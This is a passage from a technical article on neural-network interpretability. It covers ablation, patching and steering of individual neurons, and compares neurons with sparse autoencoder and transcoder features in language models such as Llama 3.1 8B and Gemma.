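| Zero ablation | 0 | −2.0 | Everything the neuron adds |
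| Mean ablation | 3 | −0.5 | The effect of its difference from its average |
| Swapping | 1 | −1.5 | The effect of its difference between two inputs |
| Steering (doubling) | 8 | +2.0 | Whether a push on the neuron can move the output |

Zero ablation works well for a ReLU neuron that is inactive on most inputs, because zero is a normal value for it. It works badly for an always-active neuron, like A from the ranking example, because it removes a constant that later layers may depend on.

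Mean ablation keeps the constant part of the neuron's output, but the neuron may never output its average. For example, a neuron that outputs 10 on half of all inputs and 0 on the other half has an average of 5. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that fixing units at their mean damaged image classifiers more than fixing them at zero. Their networks used ReLU, so zero was probably a more common output than the mean for many units.

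Swapping, usually called activation patching, means running the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The parent" and "The parents", and copying the neuron's activation from one run into the other. The copied value is one the neuron takes on an actual input, but the result depends on which two inputs are chosen. For example, swapping neuron 4's activation between the ski slope and the snowy street changes it only from 4.4 to 3.9, which could make a useful snow neuron seem irrelevant.

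Steering multiplies the neuron's activation by a chosen number or sets it to a chosen value. This shows that the neuron can change the output, but not that it normally does. A large change may produce activations that never occur in real data, so it is best to stay within the neuron's observed range and to change some random neurons by the same amount for comparison.

These tests can be misleading when other neurons back up the one being tested. Suppose neurons b and c both have an activation of 1 when there is snow and 0 otherwise, and the output is min(1, b + c). With a snowy photograph, setting either neuron to zero leaves the output at 1, so each looks useless, although setting both to zero lowers it to 0. But if you copy b's activation from a snowy photograph into a run without snow, the output rises from 0 to 1, so b looks decisive.

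*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) argues more generally that removal and swapping measure different quantities when a network stores information redundantly. Removing an important component may have no effect, and swapping a component may have an effect even if the network doesn't need it. Redundancy occurs in practice. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) cites evidence that removing two neurons together often does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone.

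### Selective neurons and important neurons

Early ablation studies asked whether neurons with a clear preference matter more than others. Morcos and colleagues measured a unit's selectivity by comparing its mean activation on its favourite class, μ_max, with its mean activation on all other classes, μ_rest:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

A unit with means of 3 and 1 has a selectivity of 0.5. Morcos and colleagues then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's loss rose. In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so zeroing the more selective units tended to raise the loss less. These results seemed to weaken the case for studying neurons with clear features.

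Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found that the measured effect of removing a unit depends heavily on the choice of output. They removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. An average over 365 classes hides such effects, since a 23-point drop in one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

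For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class. Some of this is luck, because the worst of 365 classes will show a drop even if the changes are random. If removing a unit changed 4 percent of the answers at random, half for better and half for worse, the largest drop would still be about 4 points with 200 test images per class. Most of the reported drops seem too large to be chance, and the classes that lost accuracy usually matched the images that activated the unit.

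Zhou and colleagues also removed units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered that accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units made almost no difference.

A unit's selectivity is still only a rough guide to its importance for a class. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a correlation of only about 0.22 in absolute value between selectivity and the largest class-level drop. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

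Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, raised this objection and trained networks with a loss term that controls selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they found that networks can largely do without selectivity, and that reducing it sometimes improves performance. Selectivity may matter more early in training, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that removing selective neurons did more damage in the first epochs than later. These findings don't contradict the result for the bed unit, because a trained network can rely on a neuron that another network would manage without.

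### Effects too small to measure

The choice of output matters even more in language models. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) removed MLP neurons one at a time from a model with 250,880 and measured the loss on the tokens of its written reasoning. The median effect on the loss was 0.000024, well below the 0.0001 that rounding errors alone could produce. Rankings of neurons from two halves of the data had a correlation of only 0.059.

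Adding up these single effects didn't give the effect of a group either. Removing 100 neurons together raised the loss for 90 percent of the 50 groups tested, but the sum of the neurons' separate effects was negative in every group. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* concludes that measuring the causal importance of single neurons is numerically meaningless at this scale.

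This is convincing for an average over all reasoning tokens, but it doesn't rule out large effects on particular ones. A neuron that changes the loss by 0.1 on one token in 10,000 has an average effect of 0.00001, far too small to detect. A test of one neuron should therefore use inputs on which it is active and measure an output related to its description, as with the bed unit and bedrooms.

### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

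Arora and colleagues applied this approach to whole sets of neurons. They looked for the circuit (the set of units that produces a behaviour) that makes Llama 3.1 8B choose between singular and plural verbs. Each example pairs a sentence with a version in which the subject's number has changed, such as "The parents" (are) and "The parent" (is). They used four sentence patterns, including some with a distracting second noun. For each pattern, they used 300 pairs to choose the neurons and 40 other pairs to test them.

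The output m is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the other form. To test a set of neurons, they let it keep its activations and set all other MLP neurons to their means. Two measures follow, each averaged over the test pairs:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

Here "none" means that every neuron is at its mean, and "rest" means that only the neurons outside the circuit keep their activations. Suppose m is 5 for the whole model, 1 with every neuron at its mean, 4.6 with the circuit alone and 1.4 with the rest alone. Faithfulness is then 3.6/4, or 0.9, and completeness is 0.4/4, or 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. A low completeness score is good, despite the name, because it shows that no backup outside the circuit can perform the task. In the example with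 b and c, a circuit that contained only b would have perfect faithfulness but the worst possible completeness.

Removing every neuron separately would take too long, so Arora and colleagues ranked them with RelP. If v(x) is a neuron's activation on the original sentence and v(x′) its activation on the changed one, its score is

(v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v,

which estimates the effect of a swap. RelP calculates the gradient as if some parts of the model were constant: the attention pattern, the scale factor in each normalisation step and the factor by which SiLU multiplies its input. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals, as in a gated neuron. To see why, take a neuron that computes x × x. At x = 3 its activation is 9 and its gradient is 6, so input times gradient gives 18, twice the true value. Halving the gradient corrects this.

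With RelP, about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 MLP neurons (less than 0.05%) were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Integrated gradients, an older method that averages the gradient over several steps between the two sentences, needed more neurons and ten backward passes instead of one. The roughly hundredfold advantage of MLP activations over MLP outputs also appeared in Gemma 2 2B.

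This is strong evidence that a small set of neurons can control a behaviour, because the tests changed the real model and used new sentences, although those sentences followed the same patterns as the training pairs. The attention layers also kept working, so the 200 neurons don't produce the behaviour on their own.

### Steering the answer to a question about Dallas

Arora and colleagues also studied 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to identify the state, Texas, and then its capital, Austin. From the 257 neurons with high scores on this question, the researchers picked 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

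They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering the "state" group didn't change the top answer, which could mean that the group is unimportant or that other neurons have the same function.

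The group results show what these neurons can do but are weaker evidence of what they normally do. The researchers selected one multiplier for each group, and a multiplier of −4 reverses an activation's sign and quadruples its magnitude.

The test of a single neuron is more convincing. Neuron 8079 in layer 23 had the highest score in the "say a capital" group, and Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by fixed values from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. Changing this one neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state for most questions. One neuron can therefore have a large and understandable effect on the right inputs, even if its average effect on general text is too small to measure.

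### Whether the same neurons recur

A circuit would be a poor description of a task if every example used different neurons. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this with six tasks, including addition and school science questions, in five models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10 percent of neurons with the highest scores. The task's circuit then consisted of all the neurons that appeared in at least half of these selections. They repeated this with larger components, namely attention heads and whole MLP layers. These are the results for two scoring methods, RelP and EAP-IG, a form of integrated gradients:

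| | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's selection that is in the task's circuit | 3.9% | 4.5% | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Extra damage from removing the task's own circuit | 29.4 points | 26.8 points | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |

The second row compares the loss of accuracy with the average loss from removing another task's circuit. Components recur across examples but serve almost every task, so removing one task's circuit hurts the others about as much. The few neurons that recur are much more specific to one task. The exception was a task in which the model has to work out which person in a sentence receives something, where removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

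Li and Subramani's finding of low reuse is compatible with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed for verb agreement, because the two studies measured different things. Li and Subramani's models have at least 229,376 neurons, so selecting 10 percent for one example gives at least 22,900. If a few hundred neurons account for most of the effect, the other scores in such a selection are probably close to zero and their order is mostly noise. Even so, 4 percent of 22,900 is about 900 recurring neurons, and random selections would have almost none. Li and Subramani also found little reuse when they selected only 1 percent, but those selections were still more than ten times as large as Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons. Their tasks were also more varied than Arora and colleagues' four sentence patterns, and a circuit found from a few sentence patterns may not describe a broader task.

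The scoring method also affects which neurons end up in a circuit. For the same task, only 16 percent of the neurons that either EAP-IG or RelP selected were selected by both. A neuron that both methods select is a better candidate for a direct test.

### A search for groups of neurons

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran 10 million prompts through Llama 3.1 8B without choosing any tasks in advance. They ranked neurons by activation times gradient and kept the top five per layer. Neurons that made the list together much more often than chance would predict formed candidate "communities" of up to 128 neurons.

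They then tested the groups on new prompts by zero ablation. Their measure was the KL divergence, which is zero if the model's next-word probabilities stay the same and grows as they change. A group passed on a prompt, for a given set of layers, if

- removing the group changed the prediction by at least 0.7,
- removing nearly all other MLP neurons in those layers changed it by at most 0.2,
- removing nearly all MLP neurons in those layers, including the group, changed it by at least 0.7.

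The third condition excludes layers that don't matter for the prompt. Throughout, the researchers left a few always-active neurons in place.

At least one group passed on 10.3 percent of the prompts, compared with 3 percent for a random baseline. A group passes if it accounts for the contribution of at least one layer, not for the whole prediction. The search could have missed many groups because it covered only the last token and depended on the data used to form the groups.

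One group of six neurons makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", but removing the group changes it to "crucial". On a random sample of prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six plus four always-active neurons, out of 86,016 in the same layers, gave 0.053.

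The group also shows how backup can hide a strong neuron. In a further test on 100 prompts, Shilov and colleagues removed all neurons in the six layers except the group and the always-active ones, and then removed members of the group:

| Members of the group kept | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| All except neuron 11888 in layer 14 | 0.06–0.07 |
| Only neuron 11888 in layer 14 | 0.68 |
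| None | 4.56 |

Neuron 11888 can produce most of its group's effect alone, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. Anyone who ablated only this neuron would wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter. But in another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. If ablating a winning neuron has no effect, a useful next test is to remove it together with the other neurons that score highly on the same inputs.

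### Describing a neuron by its output

The descriptions so far state which inputs activate a neuron. An output description states what the neuron does to the prediction. An MLP neuron adds its activation a, multiplied by its vector of outgoing weights w_out, to the hidden state. In its last step, the model computes the logit of each token t from the hidden state and a vector u_t for that token. Ignoring the later layers and the final normalisation, the neuron changes the logit by

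a × (w_out · u_t).

Sorting all tokens by w_out · u_t puts the ones that a positive activation promotes at the top and the ones it suppresses at the bottom. If the product is 0.3 for "snow" and −0.2 for "sun", an activation of 5 raises the logit of "snow" by 1.5 and lowers that of "sun" by 1. An activation of −5 does the opposite, so a gated neuron's positive and negative activations need separate output descriptions.

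This works best in late layers. Earlier neurons act mainly through the layers that follow, so an unreadable list of tokens doesn't show that they are useless. It is better to test an earlier neuron by removing it on inputs where it is active and listing the tokens whose probabilities change most.

A neuron can also have several output descriptions. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits a neuron's weights into "channels", each linked to a set of tokens. Different inputs activate different input channels, but all output channels contribute whenever the neuron fires. Removing one output channel suppressed its tokens and left the other channels' tokens largely intact.

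### When the two descriptions differ

Input and output descriptions often differ because the neuron links one thing in the input to something else in the output. The automatic description of neuron 8079 is about the word "is" in statements about state capitals, while steering the neuron affects whether the model names the capital or the state. Both descriptions can be right, and they are more informative together. The neuron fires just before a capital should appear and helps the model name it.

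A neuron can also respond to a feature and suppress it. Shilov and colleagues found two neurons in layer 29 that suppress words like "fraction". In one prompt, removing them raised the probability of "fractions" from 0.21 to 0.74. About a fifth of the groups they classified mainly suppress particular tokens. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) suggests that some units in a vision transformer may likewise carry information about a feature while suppressing it. A description of only the inputs that activate such a neuron would probably lead readers to expect the opposite effect.

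In other cases, the difference suggests that the input description is wrong or incomplete. For neuron 12056 in layer 19, which scores highest at "secretaries", the automatic description mentions the Portuguese word "podem" for positive activations and "direct references to objects or concepts" for negative ones. Arora and colleagues read its top examples and found that it fires negatively on plural subjects in English, which fits its role much better.

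A neuron in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'", which is harder to explain. The description may be too narrow, or the neuron may have a second, unrelated feature. It would help to measure the neuron's activation on many texts in which "Austin" comes next, and to remove the neuron both on those texts and on texts that fit the description.

### Describing when a neuron matters

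A neuron may fire on every photograph with snow but affect the output only for ski resorts. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, describe units by the inputs on which removing them changes the prediction. They did this for single weights in MLP layers, but the method could also be used for neurons. A language model looks at the tokens most affected by the removal and writes a short program that identifies such tokens. The test then removes the weight everywhere except on the tokens the program picks out:

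recovery = 1 − (L_kept − L₀) / (L_removed − L₀),

where L₀ is the original loss, L_removed the loss without the weight and L_kept the loss when the weight remains only on those tokens. If these are 2.000, 2.010 and 2.002, the recovery is 0.8, so the description accounts for 80 percent of the weight's effect. Keeping the weight only on all the other tokens should recover little, and the program may pick out at most half of all tokens. Without these two conditions, "every token" would be a perfect description.

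On new text, 15 and 9.6 percent of the nonzero weights passed reliably in two models trained to have mostly zero weights, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two ordinary models. These rates can't be applied to neurons, because a neuron combines many weights, but the same test would show whether a neuron's description covers the inputs on which the network uses it.

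## Choosing between a neuron and a learned direction

A neuron that is hard to describe may be the wrong unit to describe. For example, neuron 2 in the small layer responds to both dogs and airplanes. You can keep it and describe it as "dogs or airplanes", split it into two features by sorting its inputs, or replace it with a direction learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or transcoder, perhaps one that responds only to dogs. Keeping the neuron requires no further training, while replacing it adds another trained network whose errors can end up in your results.

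### The argument from superposition

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some features exist only as combinations of neurons, and no ranking of single neurons will find them. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained an SAE on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer language model, and it learned a direction that responds to Hebrew text. The neuron that matched this direction best had a correlation of only 0.1 with it. No neuron had Hebrew among its top examples, so studying the winning neurons one by one would not have revealed that the layer detects Hebrew.

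Making a layer sparser doesn't stop its neurons from being polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons still responded to multiple features. To explain why, they consider a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own word. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's word with certainty but splits its prediction evenly among three words in the other contexts. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires on two contexts.

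In early human ratings, SAE units were much easier to interpret than neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors and mainly studied one with 4,096 units. One of the researchers rated SAE units and neurons without knowing which was which. To avoid judging units only by their strongest activations, the researchers divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and rated intervals separately, 412 in total from 162 units. A score above 8 meant that a unit was quite interpretable. The median was 12 for the SAE units' intervals and 0 for the neurons', so the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about the typical neuron. The study used one rater and one very small model, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models.

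SAE units also carried over better from one trained model to another. When Bricken and colleagues trained a second model from a different random start, the median SAE unit had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match there, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The SAE had eight times as many units as the layer had neurons, so SAE units were more likely to have a good match by chance. Even so, this is an advantage if you want a description to apply to more than one trained copy of a network.

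### A fourfold gap on factual prompts

*The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared neurons with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using prompts about facts. GPT-4o-mini predicted each unit's activations, and each unit was scored by the correlation between the predicted and real activations. SAE features from the hidden state after the MLP layer averaged about 0.6, roughly four times the average for neurons.

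The ratio of four is misleading, as Chen and colleagues partly acknowledge. A single fact can activate 20 or more neurons but fewer features, so the neurons' average includes many weak responses. The gap was still large when the researchers ranked units by activation and compared them one at a time, with the strongest features scoring about 0.7 and the strongest neurons below 0.4. SAE features learned from the MLP activations also averaged about 0.6, so the gap doesn't seem to come from reading the hidden state instead of the MLP.

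The features also had larger effects. Removing one from the hidden state lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 60 percent, roughly three times the effect of removing a neuron. This comparison is less fair because the hidden state contains the output of all the earlier layers, while a neuron contributes one term to it. The method also replaces the hidden state with the SAE's reconstruction, so reconstruction error may account for some of the drop.

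### What neurons offer

Neurons are the numbers that the network itself computes with. Two people who study neuron 4 in the same network are studying the same thing, and using neurons leaves the layer's activations unchanged. An SAE always leaves out part of those activations, and searching its units can't find a feature in the missing part. In the one-layer model, replacing the MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction lost 21 percent of the layer's contribution to the predictions. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports that an SAE explained 70 percent of the variance in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, and a transcoder 64 percent.

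Studying one neuron involves no reconstruction error, but summarising a layer by its most active neurons leaves a larger error than an SAE does. In the same layer, the ten most active neurons explained only 16 percent of the variance.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether neurons deserve their reputation for being hard to describe. A language model summarised what activates each unit and then predicted whether the unit would be active on new text. These are the scores for one middle layer of each model, where 1 is perfect:

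| Units | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.782 | 0.817 |
| Transcoder features | 0.790 | not tested |
| Neurons, all activations | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Neurons, only the ten most active per token | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Neurons in a random network | 0.679 | 0.656 |

Setting all but the top ten neurons to zero removed most of the gap. Neurons have small activations on almost every token, and these are hard to predict from a description. Earlier comparisons that included all activations may therefore have underrated neurons where they respond strongly. Random networks also score high, though, so even the SAE features score only 0.10 to 0.16 above them.

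In a small blind check of units from Gemma 2 2B, one of the researchers found no clear pattern in 32 of 50 thresholded neurons, 35 of 50 SAE features and 23 of 50 transcoder features. Transcoders did best, but many of their extra interpretable features responded only to surface patterns such as a particular word.

Neurons are also easy to edit permanently. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose 41 neurons in Gemma 3 27B whose top examples suggested apology or distress, and multiplied their outgoing weights by −4. In conversations designed to frustrate the model, the share of final replies that a judge rated at least 5 out of 10 for distress fell from 66 to 31 percent. Scores on two general benchmarks stayed the same.

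### Many transcoder features are copies of neurons

If learned directions capture what neurons don't, most of them should differ from neurons, and Ye and colleagues found that they do. They compared the output directions of a transcoder's features with those of the layer's neurons by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For 66 percent of the features, no neuron had a similarity as high as 0.3. Only 3.2 percent nearly matched a neuron, with a similarity above 0.9.

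Shabalin and Piotrowski also counted how often each feature fires. They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both match the same neuron, usually with a similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. They looked for such features in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

In one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, two thirds of the way through the model, neuron features made up 8.9 percent of the features but 64 percent of the activations. Among features that fire at all, a neuron feature fires about 12 times as often as another feature. Most of the transcoder features active on a typical token in such a layer are therefore essentially individual neurons.

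The summary that neuron features account for over half of activations in late layers holds for only 7 of the 13 transcoders, using the 0.7 threshold and averaging over the second half of each model. The shares range from 14 percent in Qwen 3 1.7B to 59 percent in a Gemma 3 4B transcoder.

### Which features come back after retraining

A feature that reflects something in the network should reappear when researchers train the transcoder again from a different random start. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with transcoders that keep the 64 most active features. Their counts give these approximate shares:

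| Number of features | Neuron features that recur | Other features that recur |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 94% | 9% |
| 256,000 | 89% | 3% |
| 1 million | 91% | 1% |

This is strong evidence that neuron features are the stable part of these transcoders, but the pattern doesn't hold for JumpReLU transcoders, in which each feature has its own learned threshold. A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features had about 13,000 neuron features and 67,000 features that recurred, so at least 54,000 recurring features matched no single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski leave open what those features are.

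Initialization also affects which features a transcoder learns. Starting the features' input directions at those of neurons raised the share with an input similarity above 0.5 from 11 to 92 percent, and the transcoder reached the same loss. Two transcoders can therefore fit a layer equally well with different features. This is a reason for caution about any one set of learned features, and about treating the number of neuron features as a fixed property of the model.

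Another test compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the real layer's. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about 0.3 for its neuron features alone, and 0.05 for all the other features together. The other features help reproduce the layer's output, but they seem to do little to capture how that output responds to small changes in the input. The test doesn't cover large changes, such as ablation.

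A case study by Shabalin and Piotrowski uses ablation to study addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier work had traced addition to 28 neurons in one layer, and setting them to zero cut accuracy from 94.3 to 23.6 percent. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the hidden state, and removing them cut accuracy to 30.6 percent. Of these features, 63 closely matched neurons. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect.

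### A more faithful replacement, with extra training

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, in several models, the top neurons with the trained linear correction preserved the model's predictions better than a transcoder did, although the transcoders reproduced the layer's output values better. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture doesn't matter for the model's behaviour.

The comparison is biased towards the neurons, however. The researchers trained the correction partly to minimise KL divergence, the same measure of changed predictions on which the neurons then scored better. They don't appear to have given the transcoders the same extra training. The result shows that the top neurons contain enough information to recover most of the predictions, but a transcoder with a similar correction might do equally well.

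Another measure, the replacement score, is used with attribution graphs, which trace how active units lead to an output. It measures the share of influence that passes through the chosen units instead of through error terms. With 10 to 100 units per token, neurons scored higher than the transcoders with a fixed number of active features but lower than Google's Gemma Scope transcoders.

### When the neuron is near its own maximum

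In their excerpt-matching test, Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten text excerpts that activate one unit, ten that activate another, and a new excerpt to assign to one of the two. The most useful result for studying winning neurons is that neurons did as well as transcoder features at the top of their activation range, but not across the full range.

To cover the whole range, the researchers sorted each unit's excerpts by activation, divided them into ten equal groups and drew one excerpt from each. Most activations are weak, so this version mostly tests weak responses. The drop is consistent with the BERT and butterfly results.

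Winning neurons are not necessarily as interpretable as transcoder features, because a neuron can have the highest activation in its layer even when that activation is low compared with its activations on other inputs. Suppose a neuron wins on a sentence with an activation of 5, but its top ten examples are all above 20. A description based on those examples may not apply to the sentence, so the relevant result is the one for the whole range of activations.

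The test also doesn't show that a neuron is monosemantic at the top of its range. If neuron 2's ten excerpts showed five dogs and five airplanes, a new excerpt about a dog would still match them better than it would match the excerpts for a randomly chosen neuron that responds to legal terms. The result supports describing how a neuron behaves near its maximum activation, but the description still has to predict activations on new inputs.

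### Word pairs and early layers

Transcoders have a clear advantage over neurons for very specific features. For each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski searched the first six layers for the unit that best separated texts with the pair from texts with only one of the two words. In Gemma 3 4B, the chosen unit's top example contained the word pair in 75.6 percent of cases for transcoder features and 0.0 percent for neurons.

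The neurons in these layers still carried the information. A single neuron reached an average AUC of 0.85 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and eight neurons together reached 0.98 to 0.99. We would expect this under superposition, because the pair is easy to read from a combination of neurons but no neuron is devoted to it. The results also show that a neuron can detect a concept fairly well in a test even though it responds most strongly to something else.

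A transcoder's performance depends heavily on its training. In Qwen 3 4B, the top example contained the pair for 21.7 percent of pairs with a transcoder trained to work at several sizes, 2.6 percent with an ordinary transcoder, and 0.6 percent with neurons. The 75.6 percent is therefore a good result for one transcoder, and others may do much worse.

Neuron features are also less common in early layers. In the attribution graphs, they made up at most 33 percent of the nodes in the first third of each model. In the last third, they made up at least 40 percent for all but one transcoder, which had about 38 percent. A winning neuron in an early layer is therefore more likely to be one part of a distributed feature.

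On 113 classification tasks testing broader concepts, including sentiment, programming code and language, the best single neuron matched or beat the best transcoder feature in all eight models, with an average lead of 0.01 to 0.07 in AUC.

### Splitting a neuron by clustering its inputs

If a neuron has several meanings, the other neurons that are active at the same time can separate them. For one sign of a neuron's activation, Shabalin and Piotrowski

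1. collect up to 4,096 contexts in which the neuron is most active,
2. record the activations of the other neurons in the layer on each context, leaving out the eight that fire most often,
3. group the contexts by the cosine similarity of these activations, using k-means with 16 clusters,
4. check whether a language model can assign new contexts to the right cluster.

Here is a made-up example with four photographs that activate neuron 2 and two other neurons in a larger version of the layer:

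| Photograph | "Fur" neuron | "Sky" neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 4 | 1 |
| Dog on a beach | 3 | 2 |
| Airplane in flight | 0 | 5 |
| Airplane on a runway | 1 | 3 |

The two dogs have a similarity of 0.94 and the two airplanes 0.95, while the dog on the lawn and the airplane in flight have a similarity of only 0.24, so the clusters are dogs and airplanes. Adding a neuron with an activation of 20 on every photograph would raise the 0.24 to 0.96 and make all four photographs look alike, so it is important to leave out always-active neurons.

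For example, neuron 5039 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B is active when the model translates the Russian word for "red". The contexts that activate it most strongly include the word "red", but also transparency, visibility, displaying and "redirect". Two transcoder features pick out only the contexts with "red". One of them is close to a sum of four neurons, mainly 0.68 times neuron 5039 and 0.38 times a neuron for colour words. This sum has a similarity of 0.85 with the feature's output direction, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. Here the learned direction adds the neurons that disambiguate neuron 5039.

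K-means clustering takes little compute and worked well in tests on 50 neurons from the same layer, where a language model could tell the clusters apart about as well as groups based on transcoder features. K-means returns as many clusters as you ask for, so getting 16 clusters doesn't mean that a neuron has 16 meanings. A sensible check is to give a reader 25 new contexts from two clusters and merge the clusters if the reader gets fewer than 18 right, since guessing produces 18 or more only about 2 percent of the time. Each remaining cluster then needs its own description and score on new inputs.

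### A decision procedure

The evidence comparing neurons with transcoder features comes from language models, mostly dense ones, in which every token uses the whole MLP. For those models, the following order avoids unnecessary training:

1. **Check the layer.** In the hidden state, use a learned direction, because single entries have no special status there. In an MLP layer, start with the neuron, split by sign.
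2. **Find the activation's place in the neuron's own range.** If it is among the top 1 percent of the neuron's activations, keep the neuron and limit the description to that range. This cutoff is a rule of thumb.
3. **For weaker activations, sample the whole range.** Keep the neuron if one description predicts new activations well. If the inputs fall into distinct groups, split it.
4. **Replace the neuron if splitting fails.** In an early layer, or if you are looking for a specific phrase, try a transcoder feature sooner.
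5. **Compare the learned feature with the neurons.** If its input and output directions both match one neuron with a similarity above 0.7, report the neuron as well. Otherwise, check whether the feature recurs in a second training run.

For mixture-of-experts models, neurons are a better default than transcoder features. Each layer in these models contains many small MLPs, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. A layer in Qwen 3.5 35B has 131,584 neurons, and a typical transcoder has only about twice as many features. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend at least four times as many features as neurons, which in practice rules out transcoders for these models. In Gemma 4 26B, expert neurons had the right word pair in their top example for 20.1 percent of pairs, far more than in the dense models. For image classifiers, starting with channels is reasonable because rotating the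 basis makes fewer units match human concepts, but these results don't show how channels compare with transcoder features.

This order can change with the purpose. Neurons are the better start for explaining or editing one output, and the circuits that Arora and colleagues found show that a few hundred can be enough. An SAE or transcoder is better for surveying a layer for concepts nobody has thought of, because it can find features like the one for Hebrew. SAEs may also be better at separating two properties that usually occur together, such as gender and profession. On a test of this in Gemma 2 2B, they scored 0.17 and the top ten neurons scored 0.05, although Ye and colleagues warn that these scores are unstable.

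When compute is limited, neurons, clustering and any transcoder already released for the model are good choices. The clustering test needed only a million tokens. Shabalin and Piotrowski used about 490 million tokens to train one transcoder for one layer, and checking which features recur takes a second run, which doubles that. If you don't have enough compute for the second run, you can still test whether the transcoder was a worthwhile replacement for the neurons by ablating the feature in the original model and comparing the result with its closest neurons, which takes less compute.
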